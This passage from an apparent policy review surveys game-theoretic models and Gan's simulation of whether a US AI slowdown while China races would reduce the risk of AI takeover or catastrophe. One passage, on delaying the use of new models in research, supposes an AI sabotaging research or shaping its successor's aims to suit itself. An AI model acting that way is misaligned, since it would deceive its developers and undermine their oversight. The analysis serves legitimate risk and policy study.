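If a leader that is 0.2 ahead in net performance slows down until it is 0.1 behind, its chance of winning falls from 55% to 48% when *m*, the decisiveness of the race, is 1, and from 98% to 12% when *m* is 20. Decisive races are also usually more dangerous, because an advantage gained by cutting corners is more likely to win the race. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low when nobody knows which approach will work and high when a new technology refines an existing one. If that is right, a slowdown reduces a leader's chance of winning less while the route to superintelligence is still unclear. This counts against Aschenbrenner's advice to save the lead for later, although safety work may also be less useful early on.

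Luck also affects whether information makes a race safer. Two states that learn each other's capabilities may find that they are far apart and feel less pressure to race, or that they are close together and drop their precautions. In one illustrative case, with an enmity of 0.9, public information is safer than private information when *m* is below 6 and more dangerous when it is above 6. Publishing accurate measurements of the American lead could therefore make the race safer or more dangerous, depending on how large the lead was and how much each side thought a small lead was worth.

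The results so far assume that only the winner's carelessness matters. Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider a race in which the loser's carelessness matters too, as it would if both states ran dangerous tests along the way. Overall safety is then a weighted average of the two states' safety levels. When neither state knows its own capability, enmity is complete, and the weights are equal, each state takes only half as much care as it would if only the winner's safety counted (unless it was already so cautious that the limit of complete safety applied). Safety is now a public good, because each state bears all the lost speed from its own precautions but controls only part of the risk.

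Unilateral restraint also reduces risk less if the loser's safety matters as well as the winner's. Suppose both states have a safety level of 0.6, and the leader raises its own to 1 and still wins. The risk of disaster falls from 40% to zero if only the winner's safety level matters, but only to 20% if both states' levels matter equally.

### Pacing against an advancing safety threshold

In all these games, the players choose once and the race ends when one of them wins. The economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh drop both assumptions in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), which they wrote in response to Amodei's September essay. In their model, two firms can change speed at any moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing), and a firm's capability is the sum of its past progress. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or of society's preparations, rises at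 a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no risk while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Once it is above, disaster can strike at any time, and the chance per unit of time typically grows with the firm's distance above the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

Until then, firm *i* earns a profit of exp(α*A*ᵢ − β*A*ⱼ), where *A*ᵢ is its own capability and *A*ⱼ is its rival's. Its own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at the smaller rate β. Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger in a single number, the effective hazard, which is the constant rate of disaster that would make racing from the threshold exactly as unattractive as the actual rising risk does. They then compare two strategies. In one, both firms race for ever. The other, which they call pacing, works like this:

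- A firm that is behind always races until it catches up.
- A firm that is ahead and above the threshold may race a little further, and then pauses until either the threshold or its rival catches up.
- When the two are level, they race if they are below the threshold, keep pace with it if they are on it, and pause if they are moderately above it. If they are too far above it, they race.

Which strategy can be an equilibrium depends on whether the effective hazard is above or below each of two cutoffs. In the example, α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5.

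| Effective hazard | In the example | Which strategies are equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Only racing |
| Between the cutoffs | 0.5 to 1 | Both racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | Above 1 | Only pacing |

The lower cutoff is what both firms gain from racing together rather than pacing together. If the danger is smaller than that, even a perfectly reliable mutual slowdown is not worth it to them. The upper cutoff is higher because it applies to a firm whose rival races regardless. If that firm slows down, it gives up the full benefit of its own progress, and no slowdown by its rival offsets the loss. If the danger exceeds the upper cutoff, racing forever cannot be an equilibrium, because a leader at the threshold would gain by holding back for a while even if its rival never did.

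The middle region is the most interesting for the debate about the US and China, to which Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply. They work through a case with an effective hazard of 0.9, in which the leader starts on the safety threshold, at 0.20, and the follower starts at 0.10. If the leader slows to the speed of the threshold, the follower catches up after 0.2 units of time. If the follower then keeps racing and the leader has to resume racing too, the leader's total payoff is 0.3396 times its initial rate of profit, compared with 0.3448 if it had raced from the start. But if the follower also slows to the speed of the threshold once it catches up, the leader gets about 0.370.

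So trying a slowdown leaves the leader about 1.5% worse off if the follower refuses to join and about 7% better off if the follower agrees. It is worth trying if the leader thinks the chance of agreement is at least 17%. Nobody has measured the parameters for real AI companies, let alone governments, and different values would change that threshold. Still, the example supports the argument for a pause as an opening offer, because a pause that the leader can call off can be worth offering even if the follower will probably refuse.

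In the model, only the most capable firm creates risk, and a follower adds none until it overtakes, which makes a pause by the leader especially attractive. When the leader pauses, the frontier stops advancing until the follower catches up, and the safety threshold gains on it in the meantime. If the leader was already above the threshold, some risk remains during the pause, but it shrinks as safety catches up. Losing the lead also only lowers a firm's profits, since neither firm can win outright and then dominate the other.

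The assumption that safety advances independently of capabilities also strengthens the case for waiting. If safety research needs more capable models to study, the threshold would advance more slowly during a pause. Even under this assumption, pacing has to start early enough. When safety is far behind, the leader in the model never stops racing, because waiting for safety to catch up would mean giving up a lot of growth and remaining in danger for most of the wait.

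Fudenberg and Koh's model may understate how willing firms would be to slow down, for two reasons. It treats a disaster only as a loss of the firms' own future profits, so firms that cared about anybody else would pace more readily. Patient firms would also be more inclined to pace, because the danger of a race grows over time. Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain but does not guarantee it. Even when safety advances almost as fast as capabilities can, each firm may still race because it expects the other to.

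### Hidden capabilities and trust

Pacing also becomes harder if firms can hide new capabilities. In an extension of the model, a firm's new capabilities become visible, and start to generate profit and risk, only when it deploys them after a delay *L*. A firm that secretly raced while its rival paced would gain a lead of *L* × (1 − *g*) before anyone noticed. If the danger is below the lower cutoff, mutual pacing fails however long the delay is. Between the two cutoffs, the threat to race in retaliation can deter cheating only if the delay is short enough. Above the upper cutoff, firms can keep pacing however long the delay is.

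The longest tolerable delay depends strongly on the danger. With a constant hazard above the threshold and the parameters in the table, reducing the hazard from 0.9 to 0.6 cuts that delay to about a seventh. Firms that fear the danger less therefore need much better monitoring to trust each other. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators could help by revealing progress inside a company before it deploys anything. This is a reason to embed evaluators, as Amodei's plan proposes, before any agreement on speed. The US and China have no comparable arrangement.

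Fudenberg and Koh's earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), is less reassuring about the same problem. It assumes that danger comes from developing more advanced technology, not from having it, and that a firm that stops can never start again. When the danger is high, each firm wants to stop if and only if its rival does. If each can see immediately when the other stops, both stop by a definite point. If that information arrives slowly enough, there are equilibria in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain.

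Trust also matters, because either firm may suspect that its rival will race whatever happens. With too little trust, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With a moderate amount, better monitoring can at first make things worse, because each firm loses less by waiting to see the other stop first. These results are for an irreversible stop, which is a much bigger gamble than the trial slowdown in the September paper, so they apply more to a permanent ban than to a temporary pause.

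### When a state would stop by itself

A government may fear extinction far more than it fears losing a race. The 2013 model leaves no room for this, since at full enmity a disaster and a rival's victory are equally bad. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, allow a catastrophe to be much worse. They argue that a moratorium on superintelligence could then be in each state's own interest. (Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for one.)

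The model has two players, a leading state and a lagging one, and each either races or pauses. A pause here means developing with maximum safety, so a state that pauses can still win, though more slowly. The chance of catastrophe is 15% if a racing state wins and zero if a pausing state wins. A safe victory is worth 1, a safe defeat is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage, and a catastrophe is worth −*C* to both sides. The chance of winning depends on the leader's capability gap, the uncertainty of the technology, and the extra speed a state gains by racing when its rival has paused.

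Suppose that the winner takes all (*W* = 1), the gap is 0.1 and the uncertainty parameter σ is 0.1. If both states race, the leader wins 73% of the time and the risk of catastrophe is 15%. If the leader pauses alone, it wins only 38% of the time, but the risk falls to about 9%, because the lagging state has to win for anything to go wrong. If the lagging state pauses alone, the risk hardly changes, at about 14%, since the leader was likely to win anyway. The formulas give the smallest value of *C* at which each state would choose to pause, for this gap and for one twice as large:

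| Who pauses, and in response to what | *C* if the gap is 0.1 | *C* if the gap is 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Leader, if the lagging state also pauses | 0.4 | Any value |
| Lagging state, if the leader also pauses | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| Leader, even if the lagging state races | 4.3 | 1.4 |
| Lagging state, even if the leader races | 13.4 | 16.4 |

A government with a *C* of 4.3 would accept up to a 19% risk of catastrophe to win a race it would otherwise certainly lose, but without a catastrophe. With the smaller gap, a leader that would refuse a 19% risk should pause whatever its rival does. The lagging state should do so only if it would refuse even a 7% risk. The lagging state has less to gain from caution because it has little chance of winning without taking risks and can do little to stop the leader from causing a catastrophe.

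Roussel and colleagues sort the outcomes into four "worlds". With the smaller gap, the states race if *C* is below 2.8. From 2.8 to 4.3, each state wants to do whatever the other does, so the outcome depends on trust. Above 4.3, the leader pauses whatever the lagging state does, and the lagging state then does better to pause too. Doubling the gap produces the fourth world, which they call subversion, when *C* is between 1.4 and 3.6. The leader is willing to pause, but its restraint gives the lagging state an opportunity worth racing for.

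A large lead therefore makes it easier for the leader to slow down alone, but the follower may still not join. Subversion is still safer than a race in this model. With the larger gap, the paused leader wins 62% of the time and the risk of catastrophe is about 6%, compared with 15% if both race.

The weak point is the value of *C*. A government that thinks defeat would mean permanent subjugation may regard it as almost as bad as extinction. *C* is then close to zero, and the leader races. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly fear a loss of control, and cite surveys, open letters, the international declaration at Britain's 2023 AI summit and the new AI safety institutes. Most of this evidence concerns public opinion and institutions in democracies. It is weak evidence of how China's leaders would weigh a catastrophe against defeat, which a pause by the lagging state depends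 on.

### When going faster is safer

The models above all treat speed as a source of danger, but *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) shows that speed can also reduce danger. The paper models technology as a whole, with no rival players. It begins with pure state risk, which depends only on the current level of technology. The hazard accumulated in passing through a range of levels is then the yearly risk at each level multiplied by the time spent there, summed over the levels, so moving twice as fast halves it. Stopping at a dangerous level is the worst choice, because if the yearly risk never falls, a catastrophe must eventually happen.

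Growth can also help by making people richer. As their incomes rise, extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so they should be willing to give up more for safety. Risk could therefore rise at first and fall later. In a simulation with a current yearly risk of about 0.1%, humanity has roughly a 65% chance of long-term survival, and jumping ten years ahead raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude in a later version of the paper that the growth rate that minimises total risk is typically positive and may well be high.

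The argument fails if safety improves over time but technological progress does not speed it up. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which danger is proportional to the level of technology, but protective measures reduce it by a factor of (1 + *t*)² after *t* years. If technology stands still, the chance of long-term survival is 37%. If it grows in proportion to the square root of 1 + *t*, the chance is 14%. If it grows in proportion to 1 + *t* or faster, a catastrophe is certain. This is much like *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, where safety advances independently of technology and racing widens the gap between them. Both papers deal with state risk, but they reach opposite conclusions because they differ on whether technological progress also brings safety.

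The case for speed can also fail for step risk, the danger that comes with each new technology. Speed doesn't change the total risk if the danger of each step is fixed, but it raises the total if rushing makes each step more dangerous. For instance, if the danger per year rises with the square of the speed, going twice as fast doubles the total risk over the same range of technology. Better policy can offset some of the added risk, but Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume a planner who regulates technology optimally, and they concede that bad enough policy can reverse their conclusion.

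Their result is therefore a good argument against stopping all technological progress forever. It is a much weaker argument against slowing frontier AI for a year or two while alignment research continues, because it assumes that all technologies speed up or slow down together, and this slowdown would change the balance between dangerous and protective ones. Gan (2026) points out in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that nobody has measured how much protection a year of alignment research would provide.

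### Whether the follower is dangerous before it catches up

The models disagree most about whose AI can cause a catastrophe. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the follower is harmless until it overtakes the leader. But that model uses one safety threshold for all developers, which amounts to assuming that Chinese developers automatically have every safeguard American ones have. If they don't, they could build something dangerous while still behind.

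In the worked example, the leader is at 0.20, the follower is at 0.10, and the leader's slowdown gives both of them 0.2 units of safe time. If the follower's own safeguards are initially adequate only up to 0.15 and improve at the same speed as the leader's, the follower passes its own threshold after 0.1 units, which halves the safe period. If those safeguards are initially adequate only up to 0.10, there is no safe period.

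Roussel and colleagues assume that a racing state carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, whichever state it is, but their model can also accommodate a more careless follower. With the smaller gap, and with the chances of winning held fixed, a pause by the leader alone lowers the overall risk as long as the follower's own risk is below about 31%. Above that, the pause adds more risk by helping the follower win than it removes by making the leader safe. The follower would therefore have to be about twice as dangerous as a racing leader for the pause to raise the overall risk, and the evidence that Chinese developers take less care does not establish so large a difference. But this comparison counts only accidents. Someone who regards a Chinese victory as a catastrophe in itself would add that to the follower's risk, which could then easily exceed 31%.

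If a follower would build an unsafe system whatever the leader did, American speed reduces that danger only if finishing first lets the US prevent it, for example through better defences, a deal or force. Both Armstrong and colleagues and Roussel and colleagues assume that winning prevents it, because their modelled races end when somebody wins. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that the loser might still develop its own superintelligence. In that case, a fast leader would add its own risk to the follower's.

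The follower's behaviour may also depend on how hostile the two sides are. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models states that decide whether to use a technology before they know how to make it safe. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the follower is not very capable, the follower does not use the risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. According to a summary by Emery-Xu and colleagues, a wider gap reduces the danger when hostility is low but increases it when hostility is high. An American slowdown that narrowed the gap could therefore make China either more or less reckless, depending on how much each country feared the other's success.

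## Estimates and a simulation of a US slowdown while China races

Game theory can show what a government would have to believe to prefer restraint, but its units are abstract. In August 2026, a week after the frontier employees' letter, the AI Futures Project estimated in months and percentages what a slowdown confined to the US might achieve. In November, Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, used those estimates in *Agreements Have a Clock* to simulate a slowdown in which a rival keeps racing. Because the estimates are judgements, the simulation can show only which kinds of slowdown would work if those judgements were roughly right.

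### Four ways to slow American developers

The AI Futures Project would start with a temporary pause, the option that needs the least preparation. Developers would have to spend all their compute on serving customers, so they would keep their revenue but could not train stronger models. They could still stockpile training data and find ways to run existing models more cheaply, so the group sees a pause as a stopgap.

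The next step would be either a limit on research compute or a delay on using new models in research. In the group's example of a limit, developers devote at least 70% of their compute to serving customers and 25% to safety research, which leaves at most 5% for improving capabilities. Regulators would find it hard to tell safety research from capability research, because much of the work serves both. The group would therefore require companies to publish the code and results of work done with the safety compute, with a few exceptions. A company that used the safety compute for capability research would then bear the whole cost but share the benefits with its competitors.

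The delay might last nine months from the end of a model's training. The rule would slow progress most if AI rapidly improved itself, so people who doubt that this will happen have less reason to object. The rule would also postpone when an AI could sabotage research or shape its successor's aims to suit itself.

The group's favourite option is the cap on assessed risk, set at perhaps 1% a month. The assessors would have the same access to the company as an employee, and the government would average their estimates. A company with strong evidence that its next step was safe could go ahead, while one that caught a model misbehaving would have to withdraw the model or reduce the risk another way. The group admits that the ceiling is extremely high. By comparison, American aviation rules allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

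In the group's worked example, takeoff at full speed lasts a year and a half and carries a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. With the cap in place, the risk falls to about 40% while the US stays ahead of China. The group says this works out to an average risk of roughly 1% a month for each of three companies. These figures are only loosely consistent, since three companies at 1% a month each would reach a combined 40% after about 17 months. If the slowdown stretched takeoff to 30 months, each company could run a risk of only about 0.6% a month to keep the combined risk at 40%. The group says it is highly uncertain about both the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of alignment, and it offers the figures only as an illustration.

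The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has made similar estimates. Greenblatt (2025) describes five plans, from a decade of international cooperation to almost no effort on safety at all. A table that charbel raphael reproduces on the Alignment Forum gives the risk of AI takeover under each:

| Plan | Main feature | Risk of AI takeover |
|---|---|---|
| A | Strong international cooperation, with about ten years for safety work | 7% |
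| B | The US government secures one to three years of lead time for safety work | 13% |
| C | A leading company spends its lead of two to nine months on safety work | 20% |
| D | A small team inside a company works on safety with little support | 45% |
| E | Almost nobody makes a dedicated effort | 75% |

Greenblatt therefore also expects a few months of lead to make a large difference if they are used well. But the plans differ both in how much time developers and governments have and in how much they care about safety, so some of the fall from 45% to 20% might be possible without a slowdown if companies took the problem more seriously.

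### Reasons to slow down even if China races

The AI Futures Project would prefer a deal with China, such as the one its *AI 2040* recommends, because a deal could gain years or even decades, while a slowdown by the US alone could gain about a year at most. The group still thinks a US-only slowdown would be worthwhile, partly because China might regulate its own developers too. Even if China did not, American regulators would gain experience that would help them run an international scheme later.

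The main argument is that the US has time to spare. The group expects China to take about a year to catch up, longer than the raw lead, because much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using methods Americans discovered. If the US stopped, China would have less to copy. If Chinese dominance became imminent, the US could speed up again.

Speeding up again in time would be difficult, because American officials would have to know how far Chinese developers had got, including with unreleased models, and act before the lead was gone. A plan to use the whole year would fail if officials overestimated the remaining lead even slightly.

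A slowdown could also give American companies time to improve their security. They are far from being able to keep out a major state's spies, so if they race to superhuman AI, China may steal it almost immediately. Developers that slowed down while rapidly improving their security might therefore have a larger lead when it mattered most. This is a strong argument against the claim that any slowdown helps China, but only if companies use the time that way.

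The group is confident that aggressive pacing should begin around the time AI can take over all of a company's programming. In August its members' median forecasts for that milestone ranged from 2027 to 2030, and they disagreed about whether pacing should begin immediately. Starting earlier would mostly lengthen the period before takeoff rather than takeoff itself. But a government that planned to wait might change its mind, or notice the milestone only after AI had passed it.

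### How Gan's simulation works

Gan builds a model of takeoff around the group's worked example and adds a follower that never slows down. The paper refers only to a leader and a follower, but their lead and catch-up time are the group's estimates for the US and China. The simulation works as follows:

1. **Compute.** The leader's stock of compute, *K*, doubles every six months whatever its policy. At full speed, 50% goes to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers.
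2. **Capability.** Capability, *F*, runs from 0, when AI can do all of a company's programming, to 1, when it beats the top human experts at virtually everything. It grows at a rate proportional to 10^*F* × √(*xK*), where *x* is the share of compute spent on capability research. With the same compute, research is therefore ten times as fast at the end as at the start. Quadrupling the compute only doubles its speed.
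3. **Safety knowledge.** Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, *S*, which grows by 0.086 a month at the usual 5% share. Each month of that research removes about 8% of the danger from all later systems. Quadrupling the share makes learning only one and a half times as fast.
4. **Monthly hazard.** The danger per month is (*h* + *k* × speed) × e^(−*S*). The term *h* is the state risk of having a system of the current capability, and *k* is the step risk of each unit of progress. Both rise with capability. If the monthly hazards add up to *H*, the probability of a catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*).
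5. **The follower.** The follower starts six months behind. Its speed is the sum of its own research and diffusion, which closes 10.6% of the remaining gap each month. It faces the same dangers at each level of capability, but its safety knowledge grows only half as fast.

At full speed, the leader needs about 15 months to get halfway up the capability scale and only three more to reach the top. Gan sets the hazard so that three quarters of the danger falls in those last three months. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, which uses the same model of the leader, Gan puts the monthly hazard at about 0.5% at the start of takeoff. By the end, a month at the hazard level reached would carry a 70% risk.

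In the simulation, a catastrophe is a disastrous failure or a loss of control over AI. Deliberate misuse, a war over AI, and a Chinese victory in which China keeps control of its AI don't count. The simulation therefore tests the claim that an American slowdown would make accidents more likely by helping a careless rival, but not the claim that a slowdown would lead to a permanent dictatorship.

### Why a six-month lead can last a year

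A follower that mostly copies slows down when the leader stops, because there is less and less left to copy. Suppose that the gap in capability is *G* when the leader stops, that the follower's own research closes *a* of it each month, and that diffusion closes a share *d* of whatever remains. At first the gap shrinks by *a* + *dG* per month. After *t* months, the remaining gap is

(*G* + *a*/*d*) × e^(−*dt*) − *a*/*d*.

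This reaches zero when e^(*dt*) = 1 + *dG*/*a*. If *u* = *dG*/*a*, the ratio of diffusion to own research at the moment of the halt, the catch-up time is

*T* = ln(1 + *u*)/*d*.

If the follower was keeping pace before the halt, it was advancing by *a* + *dG* a month, so the raw lead was *G*/(*a* + *dG*) months. The catch-up time divided by the raw lead is (1 + *u*) × ln(1 + *u*)/*u*. This ratio is close to 1 when nearly all the follower's progress comes from its own research, and it rises without limit as the follower depends more on diffusion.

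For example, suppose the gap is 100 points, diffusion closes 13.2% of the remaining gap each month, and the follower's own research adds 3.4 points a month. The follower starts by gaining 16.6 points a month, and at that rate it would close the gap in six months. But after six months 31 points remain and diffusion adds only about 4 points a month, so the follower needs another six months to catch up. Here *u* is about 3.9, and the catch-up time is twice the raw lead.

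Gan uses this relationship in reverse to estimate how much of the follower's progress comes from diffusion. If the raw lead is six months and the catch-up time is a year, the share must be about 80%. It would be 94% with a raw lead of four months and 58% with eight months. The full simulation gives 81% for a six-month lead. It uses a lower diffusion rate than the example because the follower's own research speeds up as its compute grows and its AI improves.

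The year of breathing room therefore depends on how much China copies. Gan also works out the catch-up time for followers that are still six months behind but rely more on their own research:

| Share of progress from diffusion | Speed of own research, compared with the leader's | Catch-up time |
|---|---|---|
| 81% | 13% | 12.0 months |
| 61% | 27% | 9.1 months |
| 41% | 42% | 7.6 months |
| None | 71% | 6.0 months |
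| None | 100% | 4.4 months |

If China's own research were nearly as strong as America's, China would take the lead well before a year-long American pause ended.

A leader that slows instead of stopping can avoid being overtaken. If both sides move at steady speeds, the follower never overtakes as long as the leader moves at least as fast as the follower could through its own research alone, because the follower gains nothing from diffusion once the two are level. In the full simulation, the US can keep its lead throughout takeoff by devoting just under 1% of its compute to capability research, compared with 50% at full speed. With 0.5%, China overtakes after about 20 months. But near the minimum, the US would keep only a very small part of its lead and have almost no time to respond if China turned out to be faster than expected.

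### What each kind of slowdown does to the risk

Gan then compares American policies while the follower races. In the main version, all danger ends when the first country finishes its takeoff. The table gives the probability of a catastrophe anywhere in the world, and how much of it comes from each country's AI. Some rows do not add up exactly because of rounding.

| American policy | Total risk | From US AI | From Chinese AI |
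|---|---|---|---|
| Race at full speed | 80% | 67% | 13% |
| Pause for 12 months and move research compute to safety | 29% | 19% | 10% |
| Pause for 12 months and move all compute to customers | 71% | 53% | 18% |
| Limit capability research to 5% of compute, with 25% for safety | 41% | 11% | 31% |
| Limit capability research to 2.5%, with the usual 5% for safety | 57% | 24% | 33% |
| Raise safety research to 25% without slowing down | 57% | 41% | 16% |
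| Cap the monthly risk | 97% | 49% | 47% |
| Delay the use of new models in research | 87% | 51% | 36% |

The pause with safety research does best. It begins at the start of takeoff, when systems are still weak and waiting is fairly safe. The leader's safety share rises from 5% to 55%, which slightly more than doubles the speed of learning. By the model's formula, a year of this removes almost 90% of the danger at any later stage, compared with reaching that stage without the extra knowledge. The US keeps accumulating chips during the pause, so it advances faster afterwards and finishes takeoff only about five months late.

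This success depends on a very favourable position for the US. China has only just caught up when the pause ends, and the US then regains its lead because its research is more than seven times as fast as China's at the same capability level. If China had more compute or better researchers than Gan assumes, the pause would have to be shorter or the US might not regain its lead.

The pause with all compute going to customers is much closer to the AI Futures Project's first option, and it barely helps. Developers still learn from watching how customers use their models, but at half the usual rate. The US also loses its lead. Timing may be part of the reason, since in the companion paper Gan starts this pause ten months into takeoff. Even so, the group was right to treat such a pause as temporary.

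Two other policies help separate the value of time from the value of safety research. Slowing down while keeping the usual safety share reduces the risk from 80% to 57%, and so does raising the safety share to 25% without slowing down. A limit that does both reduces it to 41%. That limit has the same shares as the AI Futures Project's example and keeps the catch-up time at four and a half months or more, whereas the pause uses up the whole lead. Someone who worries about both accidents and China taking the lead might reasonably prefer the limit to the pause, even though the limit carries a higher risk of an accident.

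Slowing down too much is also dangerous. If the US puts only 0.85% of its compute into capability research and 25% into safety, its own AI contributes only 4 percentage points of risk. But its takeoff then lasts almost four years, which gives China much longer to cause a catastrophe. Total risk rises to 67%, including 64 points from Chinese AI. The best limit therefore leaves the US moving fairly quickly by ordinary standards, though much more slowly than in a race.

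Other measures can make a pause longer and safer. Halving the rate of diffusion, for example through better security, lets the US pause for about 15 months instead of 12 without losing its lead, and reduces the risk from 29% to 18%. Slowing the follower's own research by a quarter, a rough stand-in for chip controls, allows a pause of 13.5 months and reduces the risk to 24%. Gan leaves out the cost of these measures and any Chinese reaction to them. But the results show that security and export controls can complement a slowdown by giving the US more time to spend on safety.

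### Why the cap and the delay backfire

Without a follower, both the cap and the delay would make the US somewhat safer: the cap reduces the risk from 75% to 65%, and the delay reduces it to 68%. When the follower races, both policies raise the global risk above the 80% in an all-out race.

The cap and the delay slow the US down at the wrong time. The hazard is low for most of takeoff, so the cap has no effect for about 13 months. It then holds the US back just as AI reaches the most dangerous levels. China, copying what the US has learned, catches up at high capability with less safety knowledge. Both countries then spend many months with systems that they cannot reliably control. The delay has much the same effect, because doing research with an older model is a much greater handicap when the newest models are improving quickly. A compute limit spreads the lost time more evenly, so more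 of it falls while systems are still weak.

A monthly cap on risk also doesn't guarantee a low total. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan calculates that an AI industry that stayed exactly at the cap for 30 months would accumulate a 77% risk. If the cap is constant, a slower takeoff means that risk accumulates over more months.

These results conflict with the AI Futures Project's preference for risk caps. The group likes them partly because they slow development late, when rushing is most dangerous and AI systems are capable enough to help with alignment. Gan's main simulation leaves out AI help with alignment. In the simulation, a month of safety research is worth just as much at the start of takeoff as at the end.

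In runs without a rival, Gan finds that the cap reduces the risk by about 11 percentage points in the standard case, but by 65 points if safety research becomes three times as productive over the course of takeoff. The latter is slightly more than the compute limit achieves. The AI Futures Project could therefore be right about late slowing if advanced AI helps a great deal with alignment. But because these runs have no rival, they do not show whether that help would outweigh the danger from a careless rival at the same level.

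The simulated policies also differ from the group's proposals. The results for the US alone match those in the companion paper, which suggests that Gan used the same settings in both. In the companion paper, the cap is about 1.6% a month for each of three companies and the delay is 21 months, because these settings shorten the US lead by exactly a year. The group suggested a cap of 1% and a delay of nine months. A 21-month delay is longer than the whole takeoff at full speed, so the 87% figure is weak evidence of what a nine-month delay would do.

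Gan's cap is also more rigid. Developers can meet it only by slowing down and moving compute to safety, whereas the AI Futures Project hopes a cap would encourage them to adopt safer designs and better monitoring. The project would also let the government relax the cap if China sped up. It warns that spending time at lower capabilities may be better if rivals can easily steal or distil American models, which is essentially how Gan explains the cap's failure. The 97% figure shows a serious flaw in any cap that counts only the risk from American AI, but for these reasons it is not a forecast for a well-designed cap.

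### What the simulation assumes

The most important assumption is that extra time makes AI much safer. Gan takes the AI Futures Project's estimate that a regime of risk caps would cut the risk from 75% to 40%, and treats it as the effect of a 12-month pause at the start of takeoff with no growth in compute. Gan then sets the productivity of safety research so that the simulated pause produces this reduction. It would be circular to cite the simulation as independent evidence that a year's pause greatly reduces risk, because a version of that claim was an input. The comparisons between policies are more informative, because the inputs did not determine them in advance.

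In the companion paper, Gan tries less optimistic values for a scenario without a rival, keeping the risk at full speed at 75%. If safety research is only a quarter as productive, a year's pause with safety research reduces the risk by 21 percentage points instead of 55. If safety research achieves nothing, limiting research compute raises the risk by 5 points because the US spends longer with dangerous systems. An early pause would still reduce the risk by about 5 points, since the chips that pile up during the pause let the US pass through the most dangerous stage faster. But this last result depends on each step being no more dangerous when developers take it quickly. If faster steps are riskier, the burst of progress after a pause could cancel the benefit.

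The rule that danger ends when the first country finishes is almost as important. It might hold if the winner's AI could prevent or contain a disaster in the other country. If it doesn't hold, Chinese developers still have to complete their own dangerous takeoff. Gan reports the total risk in that case, under different assumptions about Chinese safety research:

| American policy | Safety research half as productive as in the US | Equally productive | Half as productive, but China also adopts half of US safety progress |
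|---|---|---|---|
| Race at full speed | 99% | 94% | 94% |
| Pause with safety research | 94% | 62% | 47% |
| Limit capability research to 7.7%, with 25% for safety | 90% | 51% | 35% |

With the standard assumption about Chinese safety, the American pause now reduces the risk only from 99% to 94%, because the world still has to survive China's takeoff even if the US finishes first. This also weakens the case for racing. The most severe compute limit, with 0.85% for capability research, performs far better than the pause and leaves a 67% risk, because a slower US gives China less to copy and more time to do its own safety research. Sharing American safety research also becomes very valuable, as Rendall and colleagues argue for other reasons.

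The length of takeoff also matters. If takeoff lasts 36 months instead of 18, a race has an 87% chance of ending in catastrophe, and the best American pause reduces this to 49%, compared with 29% in the main case. The best time to begin the pause is then almost 15 months into takeoff instead of at the start. China would still catch up after about a year, so the longest safe pause covers only a third of takeoff rather than two thirds.

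Many people would start with a much lower estimate of the danger. The forecasting group Samotsvety put the chance of an AI takeover by 2100 at 25%, and surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5% to 10%, according to Gan. If American AI at full speed carries a 25% risk, the total risk from the race between the two countries is 28%. If every hazard in the simulation shrinks in the same proportion, the year's pause would leave about 7%. The pause would still remove about three quarters of the risk, but the gain would be about 20 percentage points instead of 50, so someone who mainly fears Chinese domination could more easily reject it.

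Few of the inputs are measured. The assumption that compute doubles every six months is based on observed growth in the compute used to train AI. The 18-month takeoff, the 75% and 40% risks, the lead and the catch-up time are judgements by the AI Futures Project. Gan chose how to divide the risk between state and step risk, how much of the danger to concentrate near the end, and how productive Chinese safety research is relative to American. The rate of diffusion and the productivity of safety research come from fitting the model to these numbers, so they are no more reliable than the numbers are.

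The simulation also treats the US as a single developer with a single policy. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), a companion paper about American companies alone, estimates that three racing companies would complete takeoff in 18 months, compared with 69 months at the pace that would serve their joint interests. If one company alone slows to that pace, the others slow only part of the way, and the industry gets much less of the safety benefit. In September 2026 the four main American developers, together with Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. Gan points out that the accord includes no speed limit or penalties. The US would need much stronger measures to achieve a slowdown like those in the table.

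### Why a mutual pause gets harder to sustain

A mutual pause avoids the 12-month limit because neither country falls behind. In the main simulation, a joint pause with safety research leaves a 27% risk after 12 months, 7% after 24 and about 2% after 36, if both sides comply. But both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so either could advance faster if it secretly resumed. The follower would need 12 months to catch up if it started cheating at the beginning, 8.6 months if it started after a year and 5.7 if it started after two, even though the visible gap had not changed. Inspectors would therefore have less time to discover cheating as the pause went on, and the countries would have to spend more on monitoring to deter it. In Gan's example, monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to them after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to almost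 32 months, and a verified promise by China to match American safety research extends it to about 25. These dates depend on invented payoffs, but catch-up times would shrink in any long pause that let compute keep growing. The problem would be worse between countries of similar strength, so an American slowdown that used up most of the lead before an agreement began could make that agreement harder to keep.

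## How large the American lead is

In Gan's simulation, the US has time for a year's pause because China starts six months behind and makes most of its progress by copying. Measurements of the real lead range from about two to ten months. Most of them compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed models, which run only on servers the developer controls or approves. This is roughly a comparison of China with the US, because the best open-weight models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American.

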